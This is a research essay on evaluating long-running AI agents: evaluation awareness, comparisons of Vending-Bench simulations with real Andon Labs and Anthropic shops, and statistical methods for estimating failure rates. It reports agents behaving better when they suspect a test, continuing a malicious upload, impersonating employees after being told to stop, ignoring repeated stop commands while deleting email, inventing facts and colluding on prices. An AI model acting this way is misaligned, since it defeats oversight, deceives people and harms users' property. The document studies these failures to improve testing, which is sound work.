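The easiest way to check is to tell the model that it is being tested and see whether its behavior changes. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how far models' own values biased their answers, then repeated the experiment with a note at the start of each prompt stating that it was a test. The note reduced the bias in almost all the models. This suggests that they had not already been treating the original prompts as tests, because then the note should have made no difference. If a note changes nothing, the result is harder to interpret, because the agent may behave the same way in tests and in use, or it may have recognized the test without the note.

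Researchers can also use a technique called steering to suppress a model's internal signals associated with tests. According to the reference site Longterm Wiki, this cut Sonnet 4.5's stated awareness of being tested from 80% to between 0% and 40%, and raised misaligned behavior from 0% to between 1% and 9%. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that steering modestly increased cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions but had limited effects on other tests. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the Mythos Preview results, describes a similar pattern, with little effect on deception or power-seeking.

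Anthropic offers two explanations for the Opus 4.6 result. Opus may be more likely to help with misuse in real conditions than the tests suggest. Alternatively, considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognizes misuse, in real use as well as in tests. In that case, steering removes a useful step and makes the model appear more likely to help with misuse than it is.

Editing the evidence gave a different result. Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to uploading malicious software to a public repository. With stronger signs that the internet was real, the share of runs in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of runs, the same as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the upload by the original route.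 The model's stated belief was evidently a poor predictor of its actions, although a hacking exercise is an extreme case.

Studies of open-weight models differ on how much it matters when a model says it is being tested. Bharadwaj reports that Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute found that this stated awareness inflates measured safety. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that it has little effect on the behavior of reasoning models.

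Part of the disagreement may come from treating all suspicions of being tested alike. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* distinguishes thoughts such as "the user is testing my ability" from "the user is testing my boundaries". On a safety benchmark, the model Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it interpreted the request as a test of ability. An agent that sees its simulated job as a business game may therefore behave worse than it would in a real job.

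In a talk, Petersson reports that Claude Fable 5 considered not paying a refund in Andon Labs' Vending-Bench because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". Petersson also quotes Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning about a promised refund of $3.50. Opus considered not paying too, but to save money and time, reasons that would apply equally to a real customer. Fable's reasoning alone doesn't show whether it considered skipping the payment only because it thought nobody would be hurt, or whether it was using the simulation as an excuse.

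### Which results survive

One reading of this evidence is that good conduct in a simulation is weak evidence about the field. If the agent keeps a secret because it suspects that somebody is grading it, it may not keep the next one. The problem becomes worse when a tester compares versions. Let *a* be the share of simulated days that the agent recognizes as tests. Then

measured failure rate = *a* × failure rate on recognized days + (1 − *a*) × failure rate on days it takes for real.

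Suppose an agent pays an invoice without approval on 10% of the days it believes are real and on 2% of the days it recognizes as tests. If it recognizes half of its simulated days, the tester measures a failure rate of 6%. If the next version has the same two failure rates but recognizes 90% of its simulated days, the measured rate falls to 2.8%. The new version appears to fail less than half as often, though both versions would fail on 10% of real days if they believed all of those days were real.

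On the other reading, many failures have little to do with what the agent believes. Hermes's built-in memory fills up whether the facts are real or invented. An agent that sleeps through a deadline in ReLiveGym would miss it even if it knew somebody was grading it. Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, could also distort these results, and an agent might put less effort into work it thinks nobody will use. But an agent that tries hard and still forgets the client's name will probably forget it in a real office too.

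Both readings are reasonable, and they apply to different measures.

| What the tester measures | What recognizing the test could do |
|---|---|
| Keeping secrets, waiting for approval, refusing harmful requests | Make the agent look more careful than it is |
| Paying refunds, honest bargaining | Improve or worsen conduct, depending on what the agent thinks the test is for |
| Remembering facts, resuming after a restart | Change little, unless the agent underperforms on purpose |
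| Waking and replying on time | Change little, though the agent may check more often if it expects a grade |
| Profit | Distort the part that comes from how the agent treats people |

For an always-on agent, then, evaluation awareness is mainly a problem for the restraint checks. The steering results suggest that the distortion is usually modest, but they come mostly from short audits of Anthropic's models. They don't show how an agent behaves after it has had weeks to collect clues.

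### Making the days harder to recognize

**Replaying real data** replaces invented companies and events with real ones. Andon Labs went further with its radio station by continuing the real business's history in simulation. Petersson reports that this substantially reduced apparent awareness of the simulation, especially in the first few turns, but gives no figure. In a live demonstration, he asked an agent in a copy of Andon Labs' San Francisco store whether it was in a simulation, and it answered that it was running a real store. One answer is weak evidence about what the model represents internally, and later turns contain more simulated material for the agent to notice.

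In a related method, OpenAI removes the assistant's last reply from a real conversation and has the model under test write a new one. Longterm Wiki reports "far lower" awareness on such tests. But the older replies carry the style of the model that wrote them. Li and colleagues replaced up to nine messages at the end of each conversation, and models still rated the conversations that came from Claude as more like real use. If a tester continues one model's radio station with another model, the old broadcasts may also affect how real the station seems.

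**Realistic pacing** means including quiet days, letting several messages arrive together, and having colleagues reply after different delays. **Consistent clocks** remove contradictions between dates, except those caused by dates the model's provider supplies. Both are worth doing because they also make timing scores more accurate. But the case that they help keep an agent from noticing the simulation rests on transcripts like GPT-5-mini's, and nobody has yet isolated their effect in a long simulated run.

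Realism ratings from people, such as those Barres and colleagues collected for CoworkerBench, can reveal problems that a scenario's author overlooks. But people may miss clues that a model would find, such as identical timestamps in a long log, so testers can also have a model rate realism. Petri 2.0, a version of Anthropic's open-source auditing tool, does this with a classifier that reduced models' awareness of being tested by 47.3%, according to Longterm Wiki. That figure doesn't measure how much the models' behavior changed.

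A tester can also change the agent's instructions. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that removing prompts that ask the model to reflect on its own thinking eliminated awareness of being tested, even in capable models. But if the deployed agent has those prompts, removing them means testing a different agent.

**Comparison with real logs** checks whether the simulated days pass as real. The tester can mix them with days from real use, ask several models which are which, and calculate the AUROC. A result near 0.5 would mean the models can't tell them apart, at least when asked. The real days should come from the same model as the simulated ones, because Li and colleagues found that every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's real conversations as the least test-like. If the models can still pick out the simulated days, the tester can run the restraint scenarios with and without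 a note announcing a test. A large difference in behavior would mean the agent's good conduct depends partly on whether it believes it is being tested.

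## What have long real deployments found, and did simulations predict it?

Andon Labs, the company behind the Vending-Bench simulation, has also put agents in charge of real vending machines, a shop and a café. The agents had much the same job in the simulated and real businesses, but the comparison is rough because the models, the tools and the people the agents dealt with all differed.

### A month in Anthropic's office

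In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and took requests from staff over Slack. It also kept notes, because its full history was too long for its context window.

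The customers, the money and the passing days were real, but Claudius's emails never reached anyone outside the experiment. Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee and, without telling Claudius, also played the wholesaler.

The shop lost money, and Anthropic lists five main weaknesses. Claudius ignored good offers. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it promised only to keep the request in mind. It invented a payment account and told customers to send money there. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. It managed stock poorly, for instance charging $3.00 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge that had it for free. It let customers talk it into discounts. When one employee pointed out that a 25% discount for Anthropic staff made little sense because they were 99% of the customers, Claudius agreed and announced the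 end of discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

The strangest episode began on 31 March, when Claudius described a conversation with "Sarah", a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs. When a real employee corrected it, it threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have signed its contract in person at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. The next morning it promised to deliver orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff objected, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It then claimed that somebody had modified it for an April Fool's joke, and went back to normal. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode.

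### Better tools and calmer customers

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) covers the following months, when Claudius ran on Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. It had two machines in San Francisco, one in New York and one in London. It could now see what it had paid for each item, track its customers, browse suppliers' websites and collect payment before ordering. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared as the phase went on.

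Anthropic credits much of the improvement to procedure. Claudius had to check prices and delivery dates with its research tools before quoting them, which made prices higher and waits longer but more realistic.

A second agent, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive and was supposed to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The two agents sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic suspects the business may have started to make money despite Seymour Cash.

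It is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the better models. Anthropic kept changing the tools, prompts and structure, and acknowledges that there was no clear boundary between the phases. Its staff, who were the customers, had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals. The company then let Wall Street Journal reporters try the setups from both phases. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the reporters manipulated the machine into giving away its entire stock.

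Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven similar machines that the company ran in the offices of AI companies and related firms, with six models, more than 500 users and more than $14,000 in sales. None of the agents made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs' staff regularly stepped in. One of the quoted agents signs itself as part of "Vendings and Stuff", the name Claudius gave its business, so this report and Anthropic's partly describe the same deployment and shouldn't count as two independent findings.

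The worst sale took place during a "Happy Hour", when an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 offered everything for $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck and vouchers for $50 of store credit. A customer ordered 1,000 vouchers for $1,000, and the agent let him pay out of the $50,000 of credit he had just received. After someone asked whether the offer was financially viable, the agent consulted Andon Labs and cancelled the orders.

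In another deployment, the agents asked Andon Labs' staff to issue refunds, which only people could do, and got no reply for a while. While waiting, the chief executive agent sent repeated messages about a "nuclear" payment apocalypse and created many useless notes and tasks. Andon Labs observed that such language tends to grow over time and is worst when agents write to each other.

### A shop and a café

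In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, and put an agent called Luna in charge. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna got $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. According to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026), Luna handled hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, while human attendants greeted customers and filled the shelves.

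Luna hired staff successfully but made scheduling mistakes and placed large, unnecessary orders. In August it dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the relevant policy, which it had written itself, and needed a reminder. When the news site SFGate visited in September, the shop had no customers and was losing money fast, according to Slashdot.

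The café opened in Stockholm in mid-April 2026, with human baristas and an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of the first week's orders. Mona bought 120 eggs, although the café had no stove. It suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, but the staff explained that they would probably explode. To deal with fresh tomatoes spoiling, it ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for the sandwiches.

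Mona also wrote to the alcohol licensing department under the name of an Andon Labs employee, reasoning that officials would answer a person faster. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona did the same under a different colleague's name after being told to stop.

The café has struggled despite that headline. In May, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported sales of more than $5,700 since the opening. Less than $5,000 remained of a budget of over $21,000, though much of the spending was on one-time setup costs. By November, the café was getting fewer than ten purchases on most days. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that on many days the fees for running the model matched or exceeded revenue. Andon Labs also had to pay for the coffee and the barista.

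### The inbox that was too big

The clearest case of an agent passing a long test and then failing in use involves the email of Summer Yue, who works on AI safety and alignment at Meta. In February 2026 she asked her OpenClaw agent to suggest which messages it would archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that she had tried the same workflow on a test inbox for weeks without trouble.

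The agent started deleting emails from the real inbox. Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's post and her screenshot of the conversation. One of the agent's commands was to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of messages to keep. Between 18:00 and 18:03, Yue asked what it was doing and then told it to stop three times. It carried on, and she had to run to the computer to stop it. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, whereas the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records an attempt to delete emails.

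According to Yue, the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the harness replaces the older part of a conversation with a summary to make room. The summary left out her instruction to wait.

An example with invented numbers shows why the test couldn't catch this. Suppose the harness compacts the conversation at 200,000 tokens and the agent uses 500 tokens to read each email. A test inbox of 100 emails takes up 50,000 tokens, so the original instruction stays in context throughout. In an inbox of 5,000 emails, compaction begins after about 400. Running the small inbox every day for a year, or for a thousand simulated days, would never trigger a compaction.

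The difference that mattered was therefore the amount of mail. Filling the test inbox with junk could have exposed the fault in minutes, without more days, more realistic senders or a real user. This relies on Yue's own diagnosis, which is plausible, but nobody appears to have confirmed it with a rerun. A tester could pad the small inbox until compaction starts and see whether the agent begins deleting, then repeat the run with the instruction stored where compaction can't remove it, as ReLiveGym's harness does. If the agent deletes mail in the first run but waits for permission in the second, the lost instruction was the cause.

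The failed stop commands were a second fault, which a perfect summary wouldn't have fixed. If an agent behaves well throughout its trial, the user has no reason to interrupt it, so the trial never tests whether it can be interrupted. A scenario for an email agent should include a user who changes her mind halfway through a large job and sends "stop" from her phone.

### What Vending-Bench showed in advance

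Backlund and Petersson published Vending-Bench before Project Vend began, and Anthropic calls the real shop a logical next step from it. The first phase of Project Vend is therefore a fair test of what the simulation could predict. The table also includes the later businesses and simulations.

| Failure | In simulation | In the real businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Acting on false beliefs | Treated an order as delivered before it arrived | Invented a payment account and a colleague |
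| Escalating alarm | Tried to contact the FBI over a $2 daily fee | Emailed security, declared a "nuclear" payment crisis |
| Giving in to customers | Could not occur at first, because a formula stood in for customers | Discounts, free goods, $50,000 of credit |
| Trusting the wrong person | Customers had no identities to fake | Took a lookalike Slack account for an Andon Labs employee |
| Breaking unfamiliar rules | Few outside rules to break | Nearly agreed to an illegal contract for onions |
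| Misjudging physical limits | A simple machine with known slots | Eggs for a café without a stove |
| Colluding with competitors | Coordinated prices | Not among the reported incidents |
| Mishandling refunds | Refused to pay them | Tripled them |

In the episodes in the first two rows, Claudius and the chief executive agent behaved in front of real people much as the collapsing Vending-Bench agent had in simulation. Anyone who had read the simulated transcripts should have expected an occasional episode of this kind, though not specific details such as the blue blazer.

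The failures that cost the real shops the most money came from conversation with customers, which the first Vending-Bench left out. Two of the five weaknesses Anthropic identified, the ignored offer and the discounts, can appear only when customers can talk to the agent. The losses on metal cubes also began with customers' enthusiasm for them. Simulations can expose these failures too. A language model playing a customer can beg for a discount, much as CoworkerBench's simulated colleagues press the agent for favors, and a simulated Slack can contain two accounts with the same name.

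The onion contract is a better argument for testing in real deployments. An employee asked Claudius to agree in advance on a price for onions to be bought in January, and both agents were ready to sign. Another employee then told them about a 1958 US law that bans trading onion futures. Few designers of a vending simulation would have thought to include this law, though it is easy to add now.

Agents were dishonest in both simulations and real deployments, but with different aims. According to Buteau's summary, agents in Andon Labs' competitive simulations coordinated prices, made false claims involving suppliers and refused to refund customers. In real offices in 2025, Andon Labs found that almost all deception consisted of inventing things to please a customer. An agent running on GPT-5 claimed to have a script that filled Amazon shopping carts, and kept up the story through several rounds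 of questions. Another, running on the small model gpt-oss-20b, named four people on a pricing team that didn't exist.

A tester who recorded only that "the agent deceives people" would count this as a successful prediction, but safeguards against an agent that cheats customers would be the wrong ones for an agent that gives them too much. The models may explain part of the difference. The office agents ran on models from 2025, while the evidence of price coordination in simulation includes tests of Claude Opus 5, from 2026. Mona's impersonation of colleagues served the business rather than a customer, which suggests that the newer pattern can also occur in real deployments.

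Memory is harder to compare. The simulated breakdowns had no clear link to when the agent's context window filled up, but Petersson blames the limited window for the repeated ordering mistakes at the café. Newser quotes him as saying that Mona "completely forgets" an old order once it is out of the window. He may well be right, since a café has many more kinds of stock to track than a vending machine. But this is an operator's diagnosis, and testing it would require rerunning the café's week with a longer window.

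Agreement between newer simulations and real deployments is also weaker evidence of predictive power than it seems. Andon Labs drew on its real deployments when it designed Vending-Bench 2, which includes dishonest suppliers and delivery problems. If agents now struggle with late deliveries in both settings, that is partly because the designers had already seen that late deliveries matter.

### Why field results are hard to interpret

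A real café provides only one run, and in Vending-Bench, runs of the same model ranged from a large profit to a small loss. If a real shop varies as much, its owner can't tell from one poor result whether the agent is bad or was unlucky. The early weeks of a deployment also don't reliably predict the later ones. The café "boomed" at first, then fell to fewer than ten purchases a day.

The experiment also didn't include a second café on the same street, run by a human, for comparison. A human manager might have failed there too, because Stockholm has plenty of coffee shops and a small new one needs luck as well as good management. Luna predicted a profit within three months, but Andon Labs' founders told KTVU that this was unlikely. A loss at either business is therefore weak evidence about the agent. Ordering eggs for a café with no stove is stronger evidence, because it would be a mistake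 in any location.

People near the agents both hindered and helped them. In the offices, users at every site tried to trick the agents several times a day, for example by asking for a $1 Cybertruck. An ordinary office would probably see fewer such attempts, and Andon Labs accepts that this sacrifices some realism. But the agents also got a lot of help. Baristas explained about the eggs, an employee knew the onion law, and friendly customers reminded the agents to think about profit. Andon Labs also sent its agents a daily message asking them to reflect on their goals, and a person approved every purchase. The deployment tested the agents together with these people and routines, which another operator might not have.

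The approval step also hides failures from a tester who looks only at outcomes. The users who copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile persuaded an agent to sell them MacBooks for $5 each, but no order went through, so no money was lost. A reviewer also stopped an email in which a vending machine agent asked MIT about licensing algorithms. A simulation without a human reviewer would have counted both the sale and the email as failures. To compare deployments with simulations fairly, the tester should grade what the agent decided before anybody stepped in, and record separately whether a person prevented the harm.

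Other failures in real deployments may go unnoticed. In a simulation, the tester knows what happened and can check the agent's statements against it. Andon Labs monitors its real agents with other language models, which read short, overlapping stretches of the conversation, but it acknowledges that these monitors often can't tell whether the agent is telling the truth. It therefore also has a reasoning model review longer stretches afterwards, though both checks could still miss a lie that depends on something from weeks earlier.

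Public accounts of these deployments are also selective. Andon Labs has reported its agents' failures in detail, which makes its accounts more credible, but it also benefits from the attention. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, describes the shop as having no clear purpose except as a marketing tool, and admits that covering it helps the company. The café staff put Mona's oddest purchases on a shelf called the "Hall of Shame", and readers hear about those orders but not about the routine deliveries that arrived on time.

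Reports from people who use always-on assistants at home and at work may be accurate, but they also can't show how often such agents succeed, because users with dramatic stories are more likely to share them. Goldman describes one user whose agent arranged a dry-cleaning pickup by email, checked the doorbell camera to confirm it and then reported back. Another user credits an agent with eight hours of useful work overnight. But a data scientist at a large retailer told her that most business agents "absolutely require a babysitter".

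### Ranking, rate and kind

A simulation can predict which of several models will do best in deployment, how often an agent will fail, or what kinds of failure will occur. Each kind of prediction needs different evidence, and a simulation could get one right and another wrong.

Andon Labs' work provides almost no evidence on whether simulations rank models in the same order as real deployments. A test would need several models doing the same job in both settings. The six models in the offices served different customers, and the safety report doesn't rank them by profit. Claudius improved as Anthropic moved it from Sonnet 3.7 to 4.0 and then 4.5, as expected if newer models do better in both settings. But three models would land in this order by chance one time in six, and the tools and customers also changed. Operators could get better evidence by placing two machines in one building and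 swapping the models between them every week, so that both models serve the same customers.

Field reports give few rates, and there is little to compare them with. Anthropic reports that Seymour Cash denied over 100 requests to treat customers leniently and approved about eight times as many, an approval rate of about 89%. These figures are unusually useful because they count the opportunities for failure as well as the failures. Most field reports list only incidents, such as an agent giving away a tungsten cube, and a failure rate can't be calculated without the number of similar requests. With Anthropic's figures, a tester could replay the same 900 or so requests in a simulation, check whether the agent approves a similar share, and repeat the comparison after changing the model.

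Profit is a cruder check on the simulation, which looks too optimistic about how much agents earn. Claude 3.5 Sonnet more than quadrupled its starting money on average in Vending-Bench, while its successor, Sonnet 3.7, lost money in Anthropic's office. Model fees show a similar gap. GPT-6 Astra's fees for a year in Vending-Bench 2 are a small fraction of its final balance, whereas Mona's fees can exceed a day's revenue. These comparisons involve different models and businesses, but both gaps probably arise because Vending-Bench's sales formula brings buyers to a machine with sensible stock and prices. A real café may have few customers even if its prices are right, and the agent keeps using tokens while it waits.

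The evidence is best for which kinds of failure occur, because selective reporting affects it least. One reliable account can show that an agent is capable of impersonating a colleague, even if the operator leaves out many uneventful days, but no one can calculate a failure rate without those days. The first Vending-Bench predicted the false beliefs and escalating alarm seen in real deployments. It missed the generosity to customers, which caused much of the financial loss, because it had no customers who could ask for anything. Yue's test inbox had a similar gap because it was too small to trigger the process that failed.

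Both gaps were visible in the design before the agent ran. The tester can therefore list what the simulation leaves out or keeps small, such as talkative customers, lookalike accounts, large inboxes and outside rules. A good score is not evidence about failures that depend on anything on that list. Anthropic concluded from its own shop that simulations "only get you so far", partly because of the variety of situations nobody had expected. The tester can't list those in advance, but can add one to the scenarios after it occurs in a real deployment, as Andon Labs did with its difficult suppliers.

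## How much real running time can simulated days replace?

The simplest way to find out how often an agent fails is to run it in real use and count the failures. The number of days this takes is the most that simulation could save.

Suppose the agent has the same chance *p* of failing on each day, whatever happened on the others. Its chance of getting through *T* days without a failure is (1 − *p*)ᵀ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

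(1 − *p*)ᵀ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *T* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*T*.

To show that an agent fails on fewer than one day in 100, a tester therefore needs about 300 days without a failure. If the agent fails once, the bound rises to about 4.7/*T*, and the tester needs about 475 days. Even an agent whose true failure rate is one day in 200, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of running for 300 days without a failure.

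Jung and colleagues' median run simulated 40 days in 5.9 hours. At that rate, 300 days would take about 44 hours in sequence, or about six hours with eight runs in parallel. But ten of the 40 days are days off, so 300 working days would take ten runs, or 59 hours in sequence. Days in the same run also tend to go well or badly together, so the runs may provide much less evidence than 300 independent days would.

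Even with 300 independent days, the bound on the daily failure rate would hold only for the simulated world. Summer Yue tested her agent on a small inbox before it failed on her real one. A thousand test days without a failure would have put the bound at 0.3%, but only for the test inbox.

### The self-driving car calculation

Makers of self-driving cars faced this problem earlier, with much rarer failures. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far the cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. In 2013, crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. Self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover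 that distance.

That is the best case, because it assumes that nobody dies. Measuring the death rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles of driving. The table applies the same formulas to an agent that fails on one day in 100.

| What the tester wants to show, with 95% confidence | Cars, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | Agent, one failure per 100 days |
|---|---|---|
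| The rate is no higher than this, after no failures | 275 million miles | 300 days |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 9,600 days |
| A rate 20% lower than this, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion miles | 12,400 days |

The last row matters to a developer who wants to know whether a new version is slightly better than the old one. Finding out would take 34 years of real use with a single agent, or about 18 hours with a hundred simulated copies running at once.

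Real agents can run at the same time too. If 300 customers each use the agent for one day, the tester collects 300 days of real running time in one day. But this exposes 300 customers to an unproven agent, and it measures only the agent's first day.

Waiting is a reasonable way to measure common failures. Kalra and Paddock calculated that about a month without a reported crash could show that the same fleet matched the human rate of 190 per 100 million miles. But they concluded that test drives could not provide enough evidence about deaths before the cars went on sale. They recommended adding simulation, accelerated testing and pilot studies, and warned that some uncertainty would remain even then.

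### Running the rare days more often

Importance sampling is the formal method for running rare days more often without distorting the result. The tester gives each simulated day a weight:

weight = how often this kind of day occurs in real use / how often it occurs in the test.

The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed days, divided by the number of days in the test. If a kind of day is 100 times as common in the test as in reality, each failed day of that kind adds 1/100 to the sum.

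For example, suppose the operational profile puts emergencies at one day in 200. A tester who simulated 400 days at random would get about two of them. Instead, the tester runs 200 emergency days and 200 others, with these invented results:

| | Emergency days | Other days |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real days | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| Share of test days | 50% | 50% |
| Weight | 0.01 | 1.99 |
| Failed days out of 200 | 60 | 2 |
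| Weighted failures | 0.60 | 3.98 |

The agent failed on 15.5% of the test days, but the weighted estimate is (0.60 + 3.98)/400, or 1.1% of real days.

The method worked very well for the emergencies. It estimates that failed emergencies occur on 0.15% of all days, and a tester would need about 57,000 randomly sampled days to get an equally precise figure. But 400 random days would have given a better estimate of the *overall* failure rate, which the test put at 1.1%. Most of that rate comes from two failures on days without emergencies, and the test included only half as many of those days as it could have. The tester should therefore decide which failure to measure before choosing which days to run more often.

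### When the weights fail

The weighting formula is correct only if every kind of day on which the agent could fail has some chance of appearing in the test. If nobody thought to include a kind of day, the estimate leaves out its failures, however many days the tester runs.

The assumed frequencies also have to match the real ones. If emergencies actually happen on one day in 100, the true rate of failed emergencies is twice the estimate. Simulating more days would make the wrong estimate look more precise.

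The estimate also becomes unstable if the test includes too few of the common days. With 396 emergency days and four others, each of the four has a weight of 99.5, so one failure among them would raise the estimated failure rate by about 25 percentage points.

Long runs make this harder, because the weight of a chained run is the product of its daily weights. Suppose an outage happens on 1% of real days and the tester raises that to 10% in simulation. A day without an outage then has a weight of 0.99/0.9 = 1.1, and a day with one has a weight of 0.1. Over 30 days, a run with no outages has a weight of about 17, and a run with three has about 0.013. Months without an outage make up 74% of real months but 4% of simulated ones, so a few runs largely determine the result.

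### What importance sampling achieved for cars

Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016) used the method in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* to estimate how often a simulated self-driving car would hit a vehicle that cut in front of it. They used records of more than 400,000 real lane changes from instrumented cars in Michigan to work out how often drivers leave gaps of different sizes and how fast the gaps close. They then made dangerous cut-ins more common in the simulation and weighted the results to correct for this.

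To decide how far to shift the frequencies, they simulated a batch of lane changes, found which ones led to crashes, and made similar ones more common in the next batch. Someone testing agents could do the same, starting with a small mixed batch of days and then running more of the kinds that cause trouble.

In the simulations, 4,020 miles estimated the crash rate as precisely as 47 million miles of ordinary driving, an improvement by a factor of about 11,700. Importance sampling accounts for only part of this kind of improvement. For near-collisions, the reported factor was about 2,800, but importance sampling reduced the number of simulated lane changes only from 5,900 to 364, a factor of about 16. The rest came from leaving out the miles between lane changes. For an agent, next-event advance already skips the idle time, so any further saving would have to come from using importance sampling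 to choose which days to run.

A lane change lasts seconds and involves two vehicles. On a busy highway, dozens of vehicles can each do something different every second, and the weights have the same problem as in the month of outages. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) note in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* that importance sampling becomes exponentially less efficient as the number of variables grows. They therefore changed the behavior of at most one nearby vehicle at a time, and only at critical moments. They found those moments by multiplying the natural probability of each maneuver by its estimated chance of causing a crash.

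They altered fewer than 2% of the maneuvers around the car. This cut the number of tests needed from 43.9 million to 87,400 for one simulated self-driving car, and from 141 million to 23,200 for another. Because their estimates of danger could be wrong, they drew some of the altered maneuvers according to their natural frequencies, and they recommend drawing about half this way. A tester of agents could likewise leave most of a simulated month unchanged and raise the chance of an outage only on the afternoon of a deadline.

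In a later version, a neural network learned when the other vehicles should do something dangerous. Its training left out the long periods when other drivers behave as expected, according to Mcity's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023). *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) reports that the number of simulated tests fell from 190 million to 91,000. The team also drove a real car on two test tracks, surrounded by virtual traffic. Estimating the crash rate to within about 30% took 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, compared with more than 20 million on each with virtual drivers that behave dangerously only as often as real ones.

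These savings are large, but they were measured against a simulation of ordinary traffic built from recorded driving. The 2023 experiments varied the road layout and what other vehicles did but not, for example, the weather. Importance sampling reduces the number of simulated days needed to estimate the full simulation's results, but it doesn't make the simulation more realistic.

### Correcting a simulation with a few real days

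To find out how far the simulation is off, the tester needs some matched days. These are real days that the tester also rebuilds as scenarios, with the same messages, files and deadlines, so that the agent works through both versions. Counting each failed day as 1 and each passed day as 0, the tester can then calculate

field rate = simulated rate + average of (field result − simulated result) on the matched days.

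Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. The large simulation supplies a precise estimate that may be wrong, and the matched days supply a correction.

Suppose an agent fails on 10% of 10,000 simulated days. The tester also has 100 matched days, with these results:

| | Failed in simulation | Passed in simulation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed in the field | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Passed in the field | 2 | 86 | 88 |
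| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The simulation missed four field failures and produced two that didn't happen in the field, so the average difference is (4 − 2)/100, or 2 percentage points. The corrected estimate is 10% + 2% = 12%.

The 100 real days on their own also give 12%. The benefit of the simulation is a smaller margin of error, which depends on these variances:

- For the 100 real days alone, 0.12 × 0.88 / 100 = 0.001056.
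- For the correction, (0.06 − 0.02²) / 100 = 0.000596, where 0.06 is the share of matched days on which the two results differ.
- For the simulated rate, 0.10 × 0.90 / 10,000 = 0.000009.

The variance of the corrected estimate is the sum of the variances of the correction and the simulated rate, which is 0.000605. Reaching the same variance with real days alone would take 0.1056/0.000605, or about 175 days. The 95% confidence interval narrows from 5.6%–18.4% to 7.2%–16.8%.

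Ten thousand simulated days have therefore replaced 75 real ones. A million would replace only about two more real days, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the six matched days on which the simulated and field results differed. The tester would gain much more from further matched days, or from a simulation whose results agree with the field more often.

If the simulation can't predict which days go wrong, the correction makes the estimate less precise. Suppose the totals were the same but the real and simulated runs shared only one failure, about what chance would produce. Their results would then differ on 20 days, and the corrected estimate would be only as precise as one from 53 real days, so the tester would do better to ignore the simulation. With these totals, the runs must share at least six failures for the simulation to help.

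### What the correction saved in robot tests

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, robotics researchers Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tested robot arms that pick up toy food and other objects. They paired 60 real evaluations with simulated versions and added hundreds more that were only simulated.

The savings depended on how well the simulation predicted individual real results. In one experiment, the correlation between paired simulated and real results was 0.72, and the method saved over 25% of the real trials. In a second, the correlation was 0.59, and the method saved over 20%. In a third, the correlation was about −0.05, and the simulation didn't help. The robot did well from all the starting positions, and the simulation couldn't predict the small differences in its results.

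The example above has a correlation of about 0.70 but saves more, 75 of 175 real days (43%). One reason is that Badithela and colleagues used a stricter calculation, which guarantees the stated confidence even with few trials. The simpler formula relies on an approximation that is unreliable when only six days disagree, so a tester will probably save less than 43%.

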